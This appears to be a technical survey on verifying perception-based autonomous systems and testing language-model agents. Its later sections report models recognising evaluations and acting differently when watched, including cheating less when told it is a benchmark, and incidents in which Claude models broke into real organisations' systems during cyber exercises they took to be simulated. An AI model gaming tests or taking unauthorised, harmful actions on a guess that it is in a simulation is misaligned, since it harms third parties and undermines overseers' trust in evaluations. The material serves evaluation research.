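Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images are independent draws from a distribution that never changes. Even if this is true, the measured rates are only estimates. The network never estimated "right" for the 2,101 images of an aircraft pointing left, so the model gives this error a probability of 0. At 95% confidence, however, the true rate could be as high as 0.14%. They also used a tool that turns such uncertainty into a confidence interval for the final result, but it could not handle more than four steps within two hours, and they had to ignore the transitions that never occurred in the data. *Conservative Perception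 Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) puts intervals in the table instead of single rates, which gives a conservative estimate of safety.

### When errors cluster in fog

Assuming independence can change the result much more than sampling error does. Suppose a car approaches an obstacle, and its camera takes three images before it is too late to brake. The car brakes as soon as the network reports an obstacle. The designer tests the network on 1,000 images with an obstacle and 1,000 without.

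| | Report "obstacle" | Report "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle ahead | 900 | 100 |
| Road clear | 50 | 950 |

If there is an obstacle, the car stops after each image with probability 0.9. Otherwise, it drives on to the next image or, after the third, crashes. The probability of a crash is therefore 0.1³ = 0.001. On a clear road, the car brakes needlessly with probability 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%.

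Now suppose that 10% of the approaches, and 10% of the test images of each kind, are in fog, and that fog lasts for the whole approach. The network misses the obstacle in 55% of foggy images and 5% of the others. The average is 0.1 · 0.55 + 0.9 · 0.05 = 0.1, so the table stays the same. But the probability of a crash is now

0.1 · 0.55³ + 0.9 · 0.05³ ≈ 0.017,

which is about 17 times as high. If the first miss always repeated, it would be 0.1. To cover the fog, a tolerance to sensor error like the one in the previous section would have to be at least 0.45.

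Clustering has the opposite effect on false alarms. If their rate is 32% in fog and 2% otherwise, the average is still 5%, but the probability of braking needlessly falls from 14.3% to 12.1% because the false alarms are concentrated in fewer approaches. Treating clustered errors as independent therefore underestimates the risk of failures that require several errors in a row and overestimates the risk of failures that require only one.

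Older work on driving had identified this problem. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that raising the detection rate above about 75% did not reduce collisions further, and that the length of the gaps between detections mattered much more. *The missing link* (2021) describes how rain or snow could make a system misplace an oncoming car in several consecutive images, misjudge its speed and turn left in front of it.

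The designer can fix the fog model by adding a fog feature to the state and measuring a separate error table for each condition. Errors then have to be independent only within each condition. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) does this for TaxiNet with bright and dark images. The network estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of bright images but only 53.87% of dark ones. The next table gives the probability that the aircraft strays too far from the centre line within 40 steps, given at least a 0.9 probability that it starts centred and straight.

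| Lighting | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 0.030 |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 0.323 |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 0.368 |
| Dark throughout | 0.551 |
| Drawn at random at every step | 0.307 |

The last row shows the result of using one table for all the images. It is ten times too high for bright conditions and little more than half the correct figure for dark ones.

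Designers rarely know in advance how conditions will change, so Watson and colleagues also give a bound that holds for any order of conditions. Suppose each 20-step period leads to failure with probability at most ε, whatever the lighting, when it starts from any distribution in some set. Suppose also that the runs without a failure end the period with a distribution in the same set. Then the probability of failure over k periods is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

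Errors within a single image can also depend on one another. Păsăreanu and colleagues treated errors in distance and heading as independent to keep their model simple. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) tested a similar assumption by simulating an event that disturbs several features at once. Its method reports a set of possible states instead of a single estimate. Under the wrong assumption, the set was up to 4.6 times as large as necessary, but it did not miss the true state more often than intended.

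### Contracts

A perception contract uses no probabilities, so it does not need errors to be independent. The idea goes back to work by Hsieh, Mitra and colleagues, including *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021). Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define a contract for a set R of safe states as a function M that gives a set of allowed estimates M(s) for each state s. It has to meet two conditions:

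- Conformance: for every s in R and all surroundings e in a stated range, the real estimate h(c(s, e)) is in M(s).
- Correctness: for every s in R, any estimate in M(s) leads to an action that keeps the agent in R.

If both hold, an agent that starts in R never leaves it.

For example, suppose a car is s metres to the right of the centre of its lane, and at each step it moves left by half of its estimated distance. If the estimate is s + v, where v is the error, the car's new position is (s − v)/2. To keep the car within 1 metre of the centre, it is enough that

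|v| ≤ 2 − |s|.

The contract can therefore allow an error of 2 metres in the middle of the lane but only 1 metre at the edge. This calculation proves correctness without using any information about the camera.

Conformance is harder to establish because it depends on the real images. The 2021 method learns the centre of each set M(s) from data, then computes a size and shape for the set that let a program-analysis tool prove correctness. Researchers can test on data whether the network's estimates stay within these sets, but they cannot prove it.

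Miao and colleagues use contracts while the agent is running. The agent does not know s, but given an estimate y, it can consider every state s with y in M(s), meaning every state that could have produced y. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these were the true state. The researchers learned these sets directly from data. They tested the method on a simulated cruise-control system in different weather, using 45 scenarios in which the original system had been unsafe. The new method kept the car safe in 33 of them, and journeys took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned sets did not fully match the network's real behaviour.

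*Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) also considers the worst case by checking whether any allowed sequence of perception errors could make the agent fail.

### Bounds from recorded runs

A contract requires a bound that never fails, which no finite data set can establish. Conformal prediction instead gives a bound that holds with a chosen probability. The designer records N runs and notes the largest estimation error in each. If a new run comes from the same source, its largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the N + 1 values. With 99 recorded runs, the new error is therefore no larger than the 95th smallest recorded error with probability at least 95%.

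Each run contributes only one number, so the errors within a run can depend on one another in any way. The bound still holds when fog lasts for a whole run, as long as the recorded runs are as likely to be foggy as future ones.

A single error limit for all states can be too loose to be useful. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the states into M regions and computes a limit for each. If each limit fails with probability at most α/M, all of them hold together with probability at least 1 − α. A standard verifier then computes every state the agent could reach with errors within these limits.

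The test used the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car has to roll backwards to gain enough speed to climb a hill. The track is 1.8 units long, and a network estimates the car's position on it from blurred images. The data came from 4,000 simulated runs, half for choosing the regions and computing the limits and half for testing. The confidence level was 95%.

| Error limits | Widest range of possible positions at any step |
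|---|---|
| One limit for all states | 0.939 |
| Limits that vary with time | 0.225 |
| Limits for seven regions | 0.115 |

Verification with seven regions took five times as long as with time-based limits, because the range of possible positions often overlaps several regions and the verifier has to follow each case separately.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) varies the confidence level between regions and applies the method to a one-tenth-scale racing car with lidar. In simulation, most of the estimation error occurred near a corner. With 95% confidence, the car stays at least 21.1 centimetres from the walls over 50 steps. The errors stayed within their limits in 97.4% of 2,000 test runs, but the verification took 211 hours.

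### The assumption about images is itself unverified

All four methods prove something about the stand-in, but only data can support the claim that the stand-in matches the real images. A critic can object that the proof leaves out the least certain part of the system. Waite and colleagues raise this objection against generative models, whose real-world validity they consider an open question.

This applies to their own method too. They added blur that was absent from the network's training images to show that the bounds hold for unfamiliar images. But the runs they used to compute the bounds already included the blur. If it had appeared only afterwards, the 95% guarantee would no longer have applied.

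One approach is to monitor the network at run time. Păsăreanu and colleagues derived rules that use the activity of TaxiNet's neurons to predict errors of more than 1 metre or 5°. About 82.1% of the images passed this check, and the network classified the heading correctly in 76% of those, compared with 70% of all images. If an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops after a set number of failures in a row. If failures were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.179³, or about 0.6%. Such runs could be far more common in lasting fog, which would be inconvenient but not dangerous. It is more dangerous when an image passes the check and the network's estimate is still wrong, as happened with heading for 24% of the images that passed.

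State-dependent bounds are another partial answer, because they show how much the errors can grow in each part of the state space before the contract fails. Suppose the measured limit in the lane example is 0.5 metres everywhere. In the middle of the lane, the errors could grow to four times this limit, but at the edge they could only double. The designer then knows to collect more images from the edge. This comparison cannot show how much a new kind of weather would increase the errors.

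Designers can also limit the guarantee to narrower operating conditions. The TaxiNet figures might justify using the system in bright light, where the probability of failure is 0.030, but not in the dark, where it is 0.551. Somebody then has to check the light level, which is easier than checking every estimate. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) proves a guarantee with a perception model built from sample runs, then uses data from the place of deployment to check whether the guarantee still applies there. But if the data come only from clear days, the check cannot show what will happen in fog.

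## What does a test of a language-model agent show about situations it cannot tell apart?

A language-model agent observes the world through text that a program writes before the model chooses an action. This program is the agent's observation function. In the simplest case, it fills a template with numbers. Agents that use software tools also read each tool's output, such as a list of files or a web page, and whatever the program has kept of earlier exchanges, which is called the context.

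### Verifying a model together with its prompt

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, extend COOL-MC to policies of this kind. An encoder I turns the state s into a prompt, the language model f answers it, and a parser reads an action from the answer:

π(s) = parse(f(I(s))).

The tool then builds the induced Markov chain as it does for any other memoryless policy. Each state gets a fresh prompt without context, and the random seed is fixed so that the same prompt always gets the same answer.

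The tests used five small open models, with roughly 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. A taxi must not run out of fuel. An agent on a frozen lake must reach the far corner of a four-by-four grid with four holes. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. A trader must not lose all money and stocks. The table gives the probability of failure, with policies from ordinary reinforcement learning for comparison.

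| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into a hole | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

The taxi's state records its position and fuel, the passenger's location and destination, whether anyone is on board, and how many jobs are done. The prompt includes only the position and fuel, along with an instruction to reach the gas station and four directions to choose from. It omits the actions for picking up or dropping off a passenger. Two states that differ only in the passenger's location therefore produce the same prompt and the same move. This aliasing may do no harm if fuel is all that matters. But the zeros in the first column do not show that either model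 could carry passengers without running out of fuel, since neither is told that there is a passenger.

Mistral's zero chance of falling on the frozen lake is also less impressive than it looks, because the agent never reaches the goal. Its chain has only four states, and the shortest route to the goal passes through seven squares. On this grid, the agent can stay within four squares and never fall only by answering "up" every time. It then pushes against the top edge and slides back and forth along the top row, which has no holes.

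DeepSeek-R1's zero for the taxi depends partly on the parser. The model gave two faulty answers in a chain of only six states, and the parser uses a default action when it cannot find a valid one. A different default might have given a different probability. Each figure in the table therefore describes a particular combination of model, encoder, parser and seed. Rewording the prompt changes the observation function even if the new wording carries the same information, and Gross and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the prompts.

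The method needs one query for every reachable state, and queries are slow. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, took over four hours on the 17 states of the frozen lake. Agents in use today are also far larger and keep a long context, so their actions depend on the history. A product chain would need a memory node for every possible context, which is impractical for all but very short texts. Developers instead run the agent in sample situations and count the failures.

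### When a test predicts deployment

Suppose the same policy, meaning the same model with the same settings and tools, runs once in a test and once in deployment. If it receives the same history in both, its next action has the same probabilities even if the true states differ, because those probabilities depend only on the history.

The test and deployment do not have to match exactly. The total variation between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that after every possible history and action, the distributions of the next observation in the test and in deployment differ by at most ε in total variation. Then the probability of any behaviour over n steps differs by at most nε between the two settings.

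To prove this, we compare the two runs step by step. If two distributions differ by ε, we can draw one value from each so that the values agree with probability 1 − ε. While the histories agree, the policy's action probabilities also agree, so we can let both runs take the same action and then draw the next pair of observations so that they match with probability at least 1 − ε. After n steps, the histories are still identical with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at least 1 − nε. A behaviour can occur in one run and not in the other only if the histories differ, which has probability at most nε.

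For example, if an agent fails in 2% of tests with 50 steps each and ε is 0.001, its failure rate in deployment is at most 7%. With 1,000 steps, nε is 1, so the bound is useless. The bound cannot be made much tighter, because an agent could behave well until it receives an observation that never occurs in the test, and always fail afterwards. If such observations have probability ε at each step of deployment, this agent never fails in the test but fails in 4.9% of deployment runs with 50 steps.

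The bound covers what the agent observes and does, but not the effects of its actions on parts of the world it cannot observe. Suppose a tester builds a copy of the river with a net hidden under each bridge. The agent that waits for a lead of two reports steps onto the broken bridge with probability 1/82, as it does at the real river, but nobody is hurt. To predict injuries at the real river, the tester has to count how often the agent steps onto the broken bridge, which requires knowing the true state. If the agent can see the nets, the two settings differ from the first observation onward, so ε is 1 and the bound allows any behaviour at the real river.

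### Cues that a test never shows

Two policies can act alike until some cue appears, such as a particular kind of request, and differently afterwards. A test that never includes the cue gives the same results for both, so we cannot use it to determine which policy the agent follows. Any prediction about behaviour after the cue then rests on an assumption about how the model generalises.

Drawing the tests from real deployment sessions helps, but it takes many of them to find rare cues. If a cue appears in one session out of 1,000, then 1,000 sampled sessions all miss it with probability

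0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

If a cue appears in 1 in 1,000 sessions, a test needs about 3,000 sessions for a 95% chance of including it at least once. While the cue stays this rare, it can add at most 0.1 percentage points to the failure rate. The danger is greater if a single failure would be very harmful, or if the cue is much more common in deployment than in the tests.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose test data contain hardly any snow and whose owner lives where it snows on nearly every trip. Suppose, similarly, that a cue appears in one test in a million but in a tenth of deployment sessions. One model ignores the cue and another always fails when it appears. Their failure rates in deployment are 0 and 10%, but 1,000 tests will almost certainly give identical results for both. Any single estimate the tester reports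 will therefore have an average error of at least about 5 percentage points across the two models. Srivastava proves a bound of this form for every method of estimation. If the cue's location is random and covers a share ε of the possible inputs, m tests find it with probability at most mε, even if the tester uses earlier results to choose each test.

This is a worst case. Testers can often guess which cues matter, and Srivastava also shows that access to a model's internals can make the estimate possible again.

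The most awkward cue is any sign that the session is a test. Whether a session is a test or real use is a hidden feature of the state that stays fixed throughout the run, like the broken bridge. Before language-model agents were common, Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) described the general problem in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*. They considered agents trained under a limited number of conditions and then placed in new ones. Even if such an agent sees the whole state, it does not know which environment it is in, which turns the MDP into a POMDP. They called this an "epistemic POMDP" because the hidden part is what the agent has not yet learned about its world. A language model in a test is in a similar position, and it may be able to infer more or less from its observations about which kind of session it is in.

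### How often models recognise tests

One way to measure how well a model can tell tests from real use is to show it transcripts of both and ask which are which. The usual score, called AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" rating than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition scores 1. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts and found scores from 0.76 to 0.89. Among the models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored higher than its older ones, and all three companies have released stronger models since.

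These scores also constrain nε. If two collections of transcripts differ by τ in total variation, no way of rating them can have an AUROC above 1 − (1 − τ)²/2, so a score of 0.89 requires τ to be at least 0.53. When tests and sessions differ this much, the argument from matching histories allows their failure rates to differ by more than 50 percentage points, so it gives the tester no useful guarantee.

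Much of the difference may come from the tasks. The test transcripts were mostly short questions and answers, while the real ones included a larger share of coding sessions. The style of the model that wrote a transcript also affected the ratings. All the judges rated real sessions written by Claude, Anthropic's family of models, as more convincing than those written by other models, and the identity of the model accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues partly correct for this. They also had to take their real sessions from public collections, which may not resemble any company's traffic.

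A model that correctly answers whether it is being tested may never consider the question unless asked. Li and colleagues therefore treat their scores as an upper limit on what models notice unprompted, provided the models answer honestly. Counting how often models mention being tested can instead underestimate recognition, because a model may notice a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared internal signs of recognition with written ones in six open models. From 16 pairs of prompts, they computed a direction in each network's internal activity that separates talking to a user from talking to an evaluator. At the best layer of each network, this direction distinguished honesty-test prompts from real users' prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to the honesty test contained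 no sign that it had noticed a test. The internal signal also barely predicted which answers would contain such a sign, so its absence is weak evidence that a model mistook a test for real use.

Developers have also reported that their models recognize tests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models. It also found that Claude Mythos 5 recognized evaluations at significant rates but did not always say so. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the company's report on Claude Mythos 5.2, in which a judge used readings of the network's internal activity to identify audit transcripts where the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. These made up 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. *Like US models,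 Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months.

More realistic tests can remove some of the signs that a model is being tested, but perhaps not all. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that many of the risks under study arise only in high-stakes tasks that nobody currently gives to such models. A model that knows how people use it could reasonably suspect from the task alone that it is being tested.

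### What recognition changes

A model that recognises a test may behave better, worse or no differently. Cheema's main complaint is that the 43% figure comes with no estimate of whether recognition improved or worsened the model's behaviour, or by how much.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared tests with real use for six models at OpenAI. The tests were long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models succeeded less often in the tests than in comparable real situations, and the gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. An experiment supported the explanation that these wrong ideas contributed to the gap. Telling the agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling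 it the correct purpose of the test shifted its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose shifted the rate in the opposite direction.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave agents a task that tempts them to cheat, and tested the effect of adding a line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and used a single environment and a line chosen because it seemed especially telling, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect typically is.

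Both experiments keep the model and the task the same and change only the text, much as Gross changed one reading at a time in the road-bridge study. Any reliable change in behaviour must then come from the text. This design is stronger than a comparison between tests and real sessions whose tasks also differ. A tester who had run only the version with the extra line would have reported a cheating rate of 7% for a model that cheats five times as often without it.

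### Told it was a simulation

These experiments test whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test. A model can also mistake the real world for a test, which can do direct damage. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts described a fictional exercise in which the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

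Each model started with the same text it would have received in a properly isolated test. If everything it read afterwards had matched too, it would have acted the same way in both settings, and the only remedy would have been a different policy for both or a different set-up. In July, Anthropic gave a similar explanation, calling the incidents closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. The September assessment withdraws that account. The models' tool outputs contained considerable evidence that the systems were real, and the models tended to disregard or misread it.

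To find out how much the missing information mattered, the investigators restarted the models from points within the transcripts and edited what they read. If a model acted harmfully only because it lacked some fact, supplying that fact should stop it. The three models that they studied in depth reacted differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
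- An internal research model had checked whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. In the original run it stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but in most of the reruns it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often when the evidence became clearer, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

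Mythos 5 could also interpret the evidence better than it did during the incident. Separate copies of the model, shown the same tool outputs without the earlier context, were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The observation function had therefore passed on the relevant information, so partial observability explains only part of what happened. Anthropic attributes the rest to reasoning biased towards conclusions that let the model continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task.

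Under partial observability, biased reasoning distorts an agent's belief, while recklessness is a bad choice of action for a given belief. Anthropic notes that many training environments are simulations, which may lead its models to assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 past sessions were simulated, and that the model now finds evidence 100 times as likely in a real system as in a simulated one. A correct update still favours a simulation by about 10 to 1, but the remaining 9% chance that the system is real is a large risk if the action would damage it. A shield based on belief supports would block the action, because the system could still be real.

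Tests before release had not revealed faults this severe. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and lacked a solution within the permitted scope. It has since built a simulated exercise of this kind, in which Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%.

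The newer models acted harmfully only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. If something in the text revealed the simulation, such as messages from supposed colleagues that read as machine-written, the same models might have stopped in a real system. Otherwise, they would act in a real system as they did in the exercise. The 30% figure is the same in both cases, and Anthropic is cautious about applying it to the real world.
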